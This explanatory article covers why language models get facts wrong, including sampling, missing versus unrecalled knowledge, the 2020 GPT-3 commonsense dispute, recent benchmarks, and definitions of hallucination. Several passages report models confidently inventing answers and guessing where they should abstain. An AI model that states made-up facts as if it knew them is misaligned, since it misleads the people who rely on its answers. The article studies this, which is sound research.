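# Why language models get facts wrong: missing knowledge, failed recall or guessing, and how the errors are measured

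## How a language model comes to state a fact

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and estimates which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people ask them for facts such as dates, names and titles. Some of the answers are false but read as smoothly as the true ones. An early model generated the claim that a horse has four eyes, and later models have made up birthdays and dissertation titles. Researchers disagree about how many of these errors come from missing facts, how many from stored facts that the model fails to produce, and how many from guessing. Understanding this dispute requires knowing how a model gets from a question to an answer.

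### Predicting the next token

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that, given some text, assigns a probability to each word that might follow. In the book's running example, the text so far is "so long and thanks for", and a toy model with a vocabulary of four words gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A real model has a far larger vocabulary made up of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most common English words are one token each, while a 12-word German title by Einstein is split into 27 tokens.

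To write a sentence, the program picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If a user asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*, the model gives "Charles" a high probability. The program adds "Charles", and "Darwin" becomes the most probable next token. The program repeats these steps until the model produces a token that marks the end of the response.

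The model computes every step in this loop from the text in front of it and its parameters (or weights), the numbers inside the network that training sets. It does not consult a reference work. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, contrasts this prediction of plausible continuations with the retrieval of verified facts. A plausible continuation can also be true, as it was when the model named Darwin as the book's author. But the same computation could have produced a wrong author, and nothing in the loop would have caught the error. Some products let the model call a search engine before it answers, which changes the problem by adding the results to the text in front of the model.

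### Where the facts come from

Developers set the weights in stages, starting with pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. Jurafsky and Martin compare this to a game Claude Shannon described in 1951, in which a player guesses a hidden passage piece by piece and is told the right answer after each miss. After each prediction, the training program calculates the loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the next word was "all", which the model gave a probability of 0.44, the loss is 0.82. If it was "that", at 0.08, the loss is 2.53. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

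Facts get into the weights because some tokens are hard to predict without them. Grammar doesn't determine which name follows "'A Room of One's Own' was written by", and a model lowers its loss there only if its weights come to favour Virginia Woolf. But the loss rewards predicting likely text, so it rewards truth only where the text is true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the sentences have no labels marking them as true or false.

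Researchers can check that a model's facts come from its training text by removing them from that text. In *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), researchers trained small models in pairs, one on ordinary text and the other on anonymised text, then asked both for facts without giving them anything to read. The largest ordinary model, with about 3 billion parameters, got 40.3 percent right on LAMA, a standard test of factual recall, and 39.7 percent on questions from the SQuAD collection. The matching model trained on anonymised text got 3.8 and 1.9 percent. Some of that drop may have another cause, since a model that has rarely seen real names is presumably bad at producing them, but so large a drop is hard to explain unless the text supplied most of the facts.

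A pretrained model continues text, so it may not answer a request. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of an early GPT model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and responded with another request, to explain gravity to a six-year-old. The later stages of training, together called post-training, teach the model to respond to requests. In instruction tuning, developers continue the training on many thousands of instructions paired with good responses, and the loss now counts only the tokens of the response. Reinforcement learning then raises the probability of responses that earn a reward. The reward can be based on which of two responses people preferred or, in areas such as arithmetic, on a program's check of the answer.

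Post-training affects how often a model gives false answers because the model can learn during it when to hold back, or learn to answer regardless. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a training example with two responses to the question of what malaria is. The preferred response gives a definition, and the rejected one is an admission of not knowing. That is surely the right preference for malaria, but a model that learned from many such pairs that any answer is better than "I don't know" would do badly on more obscure questions.

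### Drawing one answer from many

After all this training the model still outputs probabilities, and the program has to turn them into a single answer. The network first gives each token i a score, u_i. A function called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(u_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j / τ)

The number τ is the temperature. At τ = 1, the formula gives the model's ordinary distribution. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the tokens that are already most likely, and higher temperatures make the probabilities more equal. In Jurafsky and Martin's calculation for the toy example, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 at temperature 1 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1. At temperature 100, each of the four words has a probability of 0.25.

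The simplest way to choose a token is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one, so the same model returns the same output whenever it is given the same text. Developers mostly avoid greedy decoding for chatbots because it produces generic, repetitive prose. They usually use sampling, in which the program picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, often after lowering the temperature. As a result, the same question can get different answers each time.

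An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Someone asks a model what year the Ostrey bridge opened, and the correct answer is 1887. To keep the arithmetic simple, each year is a single token, and five years share all the probability.

| Answer | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.5 | Average count in ten samples at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1887 (right) | 0.40 | 0.62 | 4 |
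| 1889 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 2 |
| 1878 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 2 |
| 1891 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 1902 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 1 |

Greedy decoding returns 1887 on every try, so a test that uses it will mark the model right. Ten samples at temperature 1 might be 1889, 1887, 1878, 1887, 1887, 1902, 1889, 1887, 1891 and 1878, with four right and six wrong. By chance, about one such set in six would contain six or more right answers, and about one in 165 would contain none. A user who asks only once at this temperature has a 60 percent chance of getting a wrong year, even though the model's most probable answer is correct.

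However, greedy decoding does not always prevent errors. If the probabilities of 1887 and 1889 were swapped, it would return the wrong year, 1889, every time, while sampling would still return the correct year, 1887, in a fifth of the tries.

For this reason, researchers often ask a model the same question several times. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) drew eight responses per question at temperature 1 and counted a question as passed only if more than half of the gradable responses were right. The Ostrey model would meet that standard only about one time in six, though it would always pass a test that used greedy decoding.

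The variation among repeated answers can also be informative. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Three attempts are a small sample, but the different dates suggest that the model gave no single date a high probability.

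### Closed-book questions and confidence

Parametric knowledge is the facts a model can draw from its trained weights, without search or documents. A closed-book question is one the model must answer from parametric knowledge alone. The term "closed-book" goes back to *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020), in which researchers gave only the question to models of up to about 11 billion parameters. Most earlier work had either supplied an article containing the answer or let the system look for one.

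Models do much worse when the article is taken away. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested a family of small models called nanochat with and without a passage containing the answer. Without the passage, the larger versions did better than the smaller ones, and every version improved sharply when it received the passage. In many of these cases, then, the models could evidently handle the question but either lacked the answer or could not recall it.

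Abstaining, which means declining to answer or saying "I don't know", is often the best response available, but models often fail to do it. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered with mathematical jargon, Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek said "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. Researchers call plausible, confidently stated falsehoods like these "hallucinations", though the word has several competing definitions.

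To abstain at the right moments, a model needs some measure of how likely it is to be wrong. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues borrow the example of a weather forecaster. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 40 percent chance of rain, it rains about 40 percent of the time. Likewise, if a calibrated model gives its top answer a probability of 0.4 on each of a thousand questions, about 400 of those answers will be right.

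Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration, because the average loss is lowest when the probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. Later training can weaken this. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning. Even a perfectly calibrated model will get about 600 of a thousand questions wrong if its favoured answer to each has a probability of 40%, and a user who reads an answer such as "1889" does not see that probability.

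Thinking is text or tokens that a model generates before its final answer. It began as a way of prompting models to work through problems in steps, and developers now train many models to do it by default. The model predicts each token from all the text so far, including its own thinking, so thinking changes the probabilities of the possible final answers. The benefit for arithmetic is easy to see. More surprisingly, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that thinking also helps with simple factual questions that have no steps to work through. They also found that the final answer is more likely to be false if the model makes up facts while thinking. Models trained to reason still don't get the most out of thinking when they recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that they recalled facts better when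 explicitly told to think step by step, and that further reinforcement learning could improve recall.

### Three explanations of a wrong answer

A wrong answer to a closed-book question has three main candidate explanations:

1. The fact is absent, because training never stored it in the weights.
2. The fact is present in the weights, but the model does not produce it in response to the question.
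3. The model guesses where it should abstain.

Calderon and colleagues distinguish encoding failures, in which the model hasn't stored the fact, from recall failures, in which it has stored the fact but fails to retrieve it. In their title, they call these "empty shelves" and "lost keys". Words like "guess" and "know" normally describe people, and Jurafsky and Martin advise readers to treat them as convenient shorthand when they are applied to a model.

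If the model says the Ostrey bridge opened in 1889 instead of 1887, the error could have several causes. The training text may never have given the opening year, but included enough about other Victorian bridges to make a year in the 1880s a reasonable continuation. Or a local history page may have given the year, and the model completes it correctly when shown the first half of that page but answers 1889 when given only the question. Or the model may have spread the probability over a dozen years, with none very likely, and named one anyway because post-training had taught it to. The user sees the same answer in each case, and an ordinary test marks it wrong without identifying the cause.

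A model may get a question wrong because it never stored the fact, or because it stored the fact but can't recall it from that question. Calderon and colleagues give the example of asking which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The answer is Oasis. A model that misses this question may still be able to answer where Oasis first played.

Guessing, the third explanation, can occur with either of the other two. For a given error, missing knowledge and failed recall are alternatives, because the fact is either in the weights or not, at least once researchers have settled on a test for whether it is there. A model that lacks the year and a model that cannot retrieve it both have to output something, and guessing explains why they output a year instead of "I don't know". The same error can therefore be both a recall failure and a guess, and evidence that models guess too much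 does not by itself show how much they have stored. Some errors have none of these three causes, such as a falsehood copied from the training text or an unlucky draw from a distribution that favours the right answer.

The remedies also differ. Larger models and broader training text should help when the model lacks a fact. When the model holds the fact but fails to produce it, it is more promising to change the training that follows pretraining or how much the model thinks before it answers. To reduce guessing, developers may have to change how they score and reward answers. A wrong answer alone doesn't show which remedy is needed. To find out, researchers can sample the answer repeatedly, reverse the question, supply the text that preceded the fact in its original source, or give credit for admitting ignorance.

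## Wrong answers about animal bodies, and the first dispute over what they show

People disagreed about how to interpret language models' wrong answers before ChatGPT existed. In 2020, researchers and bloggers asked models how many legs a bird has and how many eyes a horse has, and got answers that a small child would reject. Some concluded that the models had no knowledge of the world, while others blamed the way the questions were asked. Those models are obsolete, but the experiments are simple, and people still have the same trouble interpreting the results.

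### Filling in the missing number

*Birds have four legs?!* (Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) introduced NumerSense, a test made of everyday sentences with a number missing, such as "a bird usually has [blank] legs". Lin and colleagues mainly tested Google's BERT and Facebook's RoBERTa, models trained to fill gaps using the words on both sides. Such a model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of filling the gap. Lin and colleagues compared only the number words, and marked an answer right if the correct number had the highest probability.

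The sentences came from an existing collection of commonsense statements. The researchers corrected or discarded the faulty ones and kept only those that every annotator accepted, which left 1,131 core sentences. About a seventh of the test covered biology, including the fact that ants have six legs. The rest covered subjects such as household objects, geometry and units of measurement. They then added versions with an extra adjective next to the number, for a total of 3,145.

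| | Core sentences (% right) | With the added-adjective versions (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 29.86 | 24.73 |
| BERT-Large | 37.63 | 27.18 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 45.85 | 35.66 |
| RoBERTa-Large after extra training | 54.06 | 47.52 |
| People without reference works | 89.7 | 88.3 |
| People allowed to use Wikipedia | 96.3 | 93.7 |

After the extra training, on 10,492 similar sentences containing numbers, the best model still got only 54.06 percent right. Lin and colleagues compare this with the 96.3 percent that people scored when they could look things up. The model's test was closed-book, so the fairer comparison is the 89.7 percent that people scored without looking things up, which is still about 36 points higher.

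BERT-Large predicted that the bird had four legs, but a control by Lin and colleagues makes it doubtful that the model had stored a false fact about birds. They replaced the animal in the sentence about legs with 1,000 random words, one at a time, and averaged the results. BERT-Large still gave "four" a probability of 39.3 percent, against 18.3 percent for "two" and 10.1 percent for "three". RoBERTa-Large also gave "four" the highest probability, at 20.8 percent. Both models ranked "four" first in a similar sentence about wheels too.

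On average, the words around the gap were enough to make "four" the most likely answer, even without an animal in the sentence. BERT-Large could therefore have given the wrong answer about birds without having stored a false fact about them. It could also have given the right answer about dogs without having stored a fact about them, so a test made up entirely of four-legged animals would have made it look well informed. Because the control averages over random words, it can't show how far the word "bird" shifted the probabilities, only that it didn't shift them far enough to make the right answer the most likely.

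Adding an adjective could also change a model's answer. BERT correctly filled the gap in one sentence about wheels with "four", but switched to "two" when the researchers inserted the word "round". Every model they tested was less accurate on the larger set. The models may never have stored the facts and may have been following surface wording, or they may have stored some of the facts but failed to recall them after a small change in wording.

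### The four-eyed horse

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to selected testers in mid-2020. It had 175 billion parameters and no post-training, so it continued whatever text it received. Janelle Shane, who writes the blog AI Weirdness, gave it only the question of how many legs a horse has, followed by a line for the answer. In ten tries she got one wrong answer (five), two right ones, and seven that were technically right but odd, including one explaining that the horse's nose does not count as a leg.

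GPT-3 did much worse on the number of eyes a horse has, getting only one try in ten right. Most of the wrong answers Shane printed were four, and one was nine. She wondered whether the temperature was too high, so she turned it all the way down, which amounts to greedy decoding. GPT-3 then kept giving the same answer: "Four. Two in front, two in back."

The repeated answer rules out bad luck. The most probable continuation, an answer beginning with "four", was itself wrong, as in the bridge example with the probabilities swapped. The single right answer in ten suggests that "two" also had some probability, but ten tries are too few to estimate it precisely. A true rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent would fit that result.

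"Two in front, two in back" accurately describes a horse's legs. Perhaps "how many" and "horse" together made "four" likely whichever body part the question named, much as "legs" did for BERT-Large. If so, the right answers about legs are weaker evidence of knowledge than they seem. This is a conjecture, because Shane did not run a random-word control on GPT-3.

She also suggested that GPT-3 may have been writing a joke. After answering the question about the horse, it sometimes went on to write its own questions and answer them with jokes, such as that the sky is blue because blue is the only colour the sun trusts. The web is full of question-and-answer jokes, and a bare question about a horse's eyes looks like the first half of one.

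In a second *AI Weirdness* post, Shane gave GPT-3 different kinds of text about whales to continue. When she supplied joke facts from a Twitter account, it wrote more in the same careless style. When she supplied a list of eight true facts, it added nine more, of which she judged four true and five false. One of the false ones was that all whales have two blowholes. When she supplied a headline promising ten amazing facts, GPT-3 wrote that some dolphins live in the desert.

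Then she pasted in the opening of Wikipedia's article on whales. The continuation was almost entirely correct, and when she searched for individual sentences, she found that most were near copies from Wikipedia. One sentence about orcas seems to have been in Wikipedia around 2008 and had since disappeared, but it still appeared in 122 places on the web, including a piece of *Twilight* fan fiction.

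Shane wrote a few accurate sentences about whale evolution herself, so that GPT-3 would have no existing text to copy. The continuation read just as smoothly but was often wrong. It mentioned a nonexistent "shovelnose" whale and claimed that most types of whale are no larger than an adult human. The same model had correctly given the humpback's length as 12 to 16 metres in the Wikipedia trial, but that information did not constrain what it wrote after a different opening.

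The whale trials are informal, and Shane chose which outputs to print. Still, they resemble the way researchers now test whether a model has stored a fact, which is to give it the text that came before the fact in a source. GPT-3 passed that kind of test on humpbacks. But a model can copy a sentence without being able to answer a question about the fact it states.

### Missing knowledge or a bad prompt

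The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took errors of this kind as evidence that the models lacked knowledge of the world. He began the argument in January 2020 with *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, an essay in The Gradient about GPT-3's predecessor. That August, he and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, extended it to GPT-3 in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020). In one of their tests, a thirsty person with a cold pours a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell anything odd, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead."

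Marcus and Davis argued that GPT-3 had learned how words follow one another in text but nothing about what they refer to. In their view, GPT-3 gave the story a bad ending because stories in which someone drinks something they can't smell tend to end badly. More training text would then make a model's output more fluent without making it trustworthy.

Marcus and Davis also published every run in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020), and the full list supports their explanation better than the single example does. At temperature 0, the drinker also came to harm when the added ingredient was bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant. They scored these as successes. But if the story ends in hospital or death whatever goes into the glass, the right answer about bleach is weak evidence that GPT-3 knows bleach is harmful. BERT-Large's right answers about four-legged animals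 have the same weakness.

The list doesn't show how common such errors were. Of 157 runs, Marcus and Davis counted 71 as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed, and they described these totals as essentially meaningless. They had designed the tests to be hard and had first tried them on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, dropping the ones that got reasonable answers and keeping no record of them.

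The reply came from people who had spent the summer writing prompts for GPT-3, above all the writer Gwern Branwen. He argued that a sampled answer too specific to be luck proves that the model has the information, but a failure doesn't prove that the information is missing, because another prompt might work. GPT-3 continued text of every kind, including jokes, fiction and mistakes, and after some openings a falsehood is the most likely continuation even if the weights also hold the truth. Shane's whale example fits this argument well.

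Marcus and Davis had anticipated the reply. They reported that GPT-3 got the grape juice question right when the prompt first explained that some mixtures are harmful and others fine, then offered a choice between "dangerous mixture" and "safe mixture". They objected that nobody can know in advance which wording will produce the right answer. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rely on the model, but a fact that only some wordings bring out is still in the weights.

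Branwen's rule has a different weakness, which is that a model can pass by luck. A coin toss would choose "safe mixture" half the time, and the number of eyes on an animal is also easy to guess. If people can keep trying prompts until one works, and failures never count against the model, almost any model can appear to know almost anything that has a short answer. The rule needs to limit the prompts and allow for luck, which later formal criteria for knowing try to do.

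In 2022, Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* that each larger model passed the tests Marcus had used to show the previous model's failures, and that critics then moved on to slightly harder tests. In a response quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Marcus granted that models had become more likely to answer any given example correctly, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but he saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. The improvement does not settle the dispute, because a larger model may pass either because it has stored more facts or because it is better at producing the ones it has stored.

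### Questions with no answer

Some of the strangest errors did not involve missing facts. In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020), the software engineer Kevin Lacker described testing GPT-3 with OpenAI's suggested question-and-answer prompt, which opened with five factual questions and their correct answers. GPT-3 correctly answered that a giraffe has two eyes, a frog has four legs and a spider has eight eyes. But it also answered that a foot has two eyes and the sun has one, that there are three bonks in a quoit, and that Queen Elizabeth I was president of the United States in 1600.

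GPT-3's answer about the foot makes its answer about the giraffe weaker evidence, since "two" may just have been its usual answer to any question about eyes after that prompt. The spider answer is also ambiguous, because spiders have eight legs as well as eight eyes. The giraffe answer does show that GPT-3 did not always give a four-legged animal four eyes. Lacker did not ask about a horse, so his results can't show whether his prompt would have corrected Shane's error.

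Lacker concluded that GPT-3 could not answer "I don't know". Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, replied that this depended on the text before the question. He changed the opening to describe a conversation with a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and responds to nonsense with "yo be real", and added two examples of nonsense. GPT-3 then answered "yo be real" when asked how many bonks are in a quoit.

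Arram Sabeti tested a longer version of this prompt at temperature 0 in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* (2020). GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions, including one about the eyes of a foot, and correctly treated 29 of 36 sensible questions as sensible. It answered that a chicken has two eyes and a spider has eight. Five of its seven mistakes on sensible questions were on ones it could not have known the answer to, such as the password to someone's email. The same weights that had earlier produced the answer that a foot has two eyes could therefore also produce a refusal, which is good evidence for Branwen's side. The earlier failure to abstain came at least partly from a prompt in which every question had an answer.

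Sabeti also found signs that the skill was shallow. GPT-3 first rejected a question about how a hard drive works, apparently because both examples that began with "How" were nonsense. Adding two sensible "How" questions fixed that. GPT-3 also rejected a question about where people learn to play the piano, when one of the nonsense examples was about where rocks learn to play it.

Davis (2022) suspected that prompts like this separated ordinary questions from unusual ones, rather than sense from nonsense. He wrote a prompt that offered GPT-3 three options: answer the question, say "I don't know", or say "yo be real" if the question was nonsense. GPT-3 gave "yo be real" when asked whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system, which is an odd question but makes sense. It gave "I don't know" when asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet, and whether Homer quoted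 the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*. It answered seven questions, five of them correctly.

Davis thought GPT-3 did better than chance at telling the three categories apart but was far from reliable, and he warned that his sample was very small. He also ran some of the questions with a simpler prompt that did not mention "I don't know". GPT-3 then gave a wrong answer to every question on which it had previously admitted ignorance, so whether it guessed depended on whether the prompt offered an alternative.

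Asking for reasoning did not fix the problem. *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* asked GPT-3 when a dead cow would be alive again, in the literal sense of eating grass and giving milk, and told it to think step by step. The answer described burial, decomposition and then resurrection on Judgment Day.

### Which errors each reading explains

Branwen's reply combined two explanations for wrong answers. The model may favour the right answer but sample a wrong one by chance, or the prompt may have called for a different kind of text. Chance can't explain the four-eyed horse, because that answer was generated at the lowest temperature, where sampling isn't random. Nor can it explain the text in which the grape juice drinker died, which was also generated at temperature 0.

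The second explanation still fits the horse example. If a bare question about a horse's eyes reads like the start of a joke, a joke can be the most probable continuation on every try. That would also explain why so many of the answers about legs were right but silly. The explanation is less convincing for the grape juice, which came at the end of an ordinary story with nothing in it to invite a falsehood. It also doesn't explain why BERT-Large gave four legs to a thousand random words in a plain statement of fact. Marcus's account, in which word patterns stand in for knowledge, explains that result better.

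But his account went further than the evidence. A model that followed word patterns on one question could still have stored the fact. To show that GPT-3 lacked the fact about horses, someone would have had to try many prompts, including text like the passages where the fact appears, and compare the results with a control. The published tests did not do this, so they left open whether GPT-3 had stored the right number. "Four" most likely came from an association with horses, perhaps strengthened by the joke-like format.

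The answers that gave the sun one eye and named a president for 1600 were failures to abstain. Changing the prompt reduced these errors without adding any facts to the weights, so neither side's theory was much needed to explain them.

### Easy questions in late 2026

Simple questions that strong models get wrong are now hard to find. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people, some in text alone and some with pictures. They form 136 groups, each with an original question and three close variants. The team kept a question only if at least one model on a test panel had got it wrong in a few tries, so the exam is biased against the models. Eighteen models then answered each question six times without search or other tools.

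On a single try, the five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time. Individual people got 90.8 percent of the original questions right, even after the researchers had removed any question that fewer than three of four people could answer. The models scored lower on consistency, which required answering all four variants correctly four times each. The top five averaged 85.8 percent on that test, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4 percent.

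Across the 18 models, 73 percent of the remaining wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a position, while 58 percent of the questions included a picture. On the text-only groups, the top nine models met the strict standard for consistency 83 to 97 percent of the time. In 8 percent of wrong answers, the model still solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise when the question had changed a detail. Other researchers had already looked for the same tendency to fall back on the familiar, using pictures of animals with altered bodies.

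The gap is also closing on SimpleBench, a text-only test of trick questions and everyday reasoning. Nine people averaged 83.7 percent, and Claude Fable scored 81.9 percent. The test's website has since crossed out its statement that people outperform every tested model. Neither exam has a category for animal facts, so their scores can't be compared directly with NumerSense's 54.06 percent.

Humanity's First Exam systematically compares near-identical questions, which the dispute of 2020 lacked. If a model failed because it lacked an ability, it should tend to fail all four variants in a group. Kelly and colleagues found only a weak tendency to do so. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon met the strict standard on 80.5 percent of groups, compared with the 77.4 percent expected if its failures were independent. Among the top 12 models, most groups with any failure had just one question that caused it.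 Yet on average about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. The questions test counting, reading and reasoning more than stored facts, but the pattern resembles the best version of Branwen's argument, that a model can make the same error every time on one wording and still answer close variants correctly.

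## What counts as a hallucination

Researchers disagree about which outputs to call hallucinations. Some compare a model's output with a document the user supplied, some with the real world, and some with the model's training text. Under some of these standards, hallucinations can include true sentences and exclude false ones.

### Support in a document

In computer vision, "hallucination" once meant a useful process of adding detail to sharpen a blurred picture of a face. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word's use for language errors to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence.

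*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) counts a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacks support in the source document, whether or not that part is true. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the document, while an extrinsic one adds material that isn't in it.

One example is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. One system's summary called his rival Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". This is an intrinsic hallucination, because Khan and the office both appear in the article but the claim that he had held the post does not. Another system placed the election in 2016, which is correct but an extrinsic hallucination, because the year isn't in the article. The BBC journalist's own one-sentence summary also gave the year, so it too contains a hallucination by this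 definition.

Annotators checked five summaries of each of 500 articles, one by a journalist and four by different systems. More than 70 percent of the summaries contained hallucinations. Most were extrinsic, and over 90 percent of the extrinsic ones were false, so for those systems it rarely mattered whether summaries were judged against the document or against the truth. The choice probably matters more now, because pretrained systems made the largest share of true additions and today's models have far more pretraining. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept a true addition if it improved the summary.

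A 2023 survey led by Ziwei Ji kept the two terms but redefined them, so that an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source and an extrinsic one can't be verified from it. *Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome them* (2023) illustrates this with a document about an earthquake in 2020. Dating the earthquake to 2015 is intrinsic, and adding a flood that the document never mentions is extrinsic. The error about Khan arguably becomes extrinsic under these definitions, since the article doesn't rule out that he had once been mayor.

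### The world or the training text

A closed-book question comes without a document, so the answer can't be judged by its faithfulness to one. As models became more capable, researchers widened the term "hallucination" to cover statements that conflict with facts about the world. Meta warned in 2021 that its chatbot BlenderBot 2 was prone to hallucinations, which it defined as "confident statements that are not true". Many papers now use the word in roughly this sense.

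In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji (who led the 2023 survey) and colleagues (2025) object to widening the term. They use "factuality" for agreement with the world and keep "hallucination" for output that conflicts with what the model had access to. An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input, and an extrinsic one is inconsistent with the training data. This substantially changes the older meaning of "extrinsic". The year 2016 was a clear extrinsic hallucination under the 2020 definition because it came from outside the article, but under the new definition it isn't extrinsic if the system learned it from its training data.

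Bang and colleagues give three examples about the Summer Olympics. In the first, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 says the latest Games were in Tokyo. This has been false since the 2024 Paris Games, but it agrees with the training data, so they call it a factuality error and not a hallucination. In the second, the model names Cape Town, which has never hosted the Games, and this is an extrinsic hallucination. In the third, the user asks where the 2024 Games took place according to a document that places them on Mars. The answer "Paris" is true, but it is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document.

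Bang and colleagues want to distinguish these problems because the remedies differ. A model that abstains more often will hallucinate less but won't know anything new, while a search engine can supply newer facts. Their argument is reasonable, but their standard is hard to apply because support for an answer could be anywhere in the training data. They address this by assuming that the most advanced models have trained on Wikipedia, and by asking about things that don't exist, such as a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse.

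These definitions also exclude any answer that some part of the training data supports. Training data from the web supports many falsehoods, so a user could receive a confident, false answer that would not count as a hallucination.

### One definition with adjustable parts

Liu and colleagues try to fit all these uses into a single definition. In their hypothetical example, a model reads a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies general questions might call it correct.

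To settle such cases, they ask whoever designs a test to state three things in advance. The reference world W fixes what is true. The view V fixes how much of that world the model can see, and the conflict policy P decides which source wins when two disagree. A truth function T then labels each claim true, false or unknown. For an input x and an output y containing the set of claims C(y), the definition is:

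y hallucinates if and only if some claim c in C(y) has T_{W,P}(x, c) = false

On a closed-book question, the model's input contains none of the reference world, so the model has to answer from its parametric knowledge. Suppose it answers that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature for his novels about alienation. Murakami has written novels about alienation, but Jon Fosse won the prize, and one false claim is enough to make the answer a hallucination.

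The example of the Ostrey bridge, an invented bridge that opened in 1887, shows how much the definitions differ. In the table, "yes" means the answer counts as a hallucination.

| Situation and answer | Unsupported by the document (Maynez and colleagues) | False about the world | Inconsistent with input or training data (Bang and colleagues) | False in the chosen reference world (Liu and colleagues) |
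|---|---|---|---|---|
| The document gives no year. The model adds 1887, which is in its training text. | Yes, extrinsic | No | Unclear | No, unless unsupported claims count as false |
| The document misprints the year as 1889. The model repeats 1889. | No | Yes | No | Only if the real world is the reference |
| The document misprints the year as 1889. The model writes 1887. | Yes | No | Yes, intrinsic | Only if the document is the reference |
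| There is no document. The model answers 1889, copied from a faulty training page. | Does not apply | Yes | No | Yes |
| There is no document. The model answers 1891, which no training page gives. | Does not apply | Yes | Yes, extrinsic | Yes |

Only the last answer is a hallucination under every definition that applies to it. Whether the first counts is unclear under Bang and colleagues' definition, because they describe intrinsic hallucinations both as contradicting the input and, more broadly, as lacking support in it. An answer that adds a true fact missing from the input is a hallucination only under the broader description.

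The first row is also a problem for Liu and colleagues' claim that their definition covers the earlier ones. Nothing in the document confirms or rules out 1887, so the natural label is "unknown", and their definition counts only false claims as hallucinations. To recover the 2020 definition, a test's designer has to add a rule that whatever the document omits is false. The framework allows this, but then the added rule, rather than the definition itself, makes the claim a hallucination.

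Hedged answers need further rules. The definition excludes "Probably 1889" because nothing in the reference world could refute it, but includes "1889, with 70 percent probability". Liu and colleagues admit that general questions have no complete reference world, so a test has to use something like a copy of Wikipedia from a particular date. The test then measures agreement with that copy.

Even so, the framework is useful for interpreting reported results. If a company reports that it has cut hallucinations by 40 percent, the number means little until the company says which reference it used. For example, a model that learned to correct misprints in documents would make fewer errors when checked against facts about the world, but more when checked against the documents themselves.

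The reference is easiest to specify in an artificial world, where a program can compute whether any claim is true. *HalluWorld* (2026), a companion benchmark, uses grid worlds, chess and computer terminals. The leading models it tested made almost no errors about what they could observe directly, but they still made errors about what they had observed earlier and about the results of an action. These tests put the facts in the prompt, so they reveal little about facts stored in the weights.

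### Confabulation and bullshit

Some critics would rather drop the word "hallucination", because it means a false perception and a model answering a closed-book question perceives nothing. In 2023 the journalist Benj Edwards preferred "confabulation", the psychological term for filling a gap in memory convincingly and without meaning to deceive. The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater rejected both words in 2024. They argued that both suggest something unusual happens when the answer is false, whereas the model produces true and false answers by the same process of predicting tokens.

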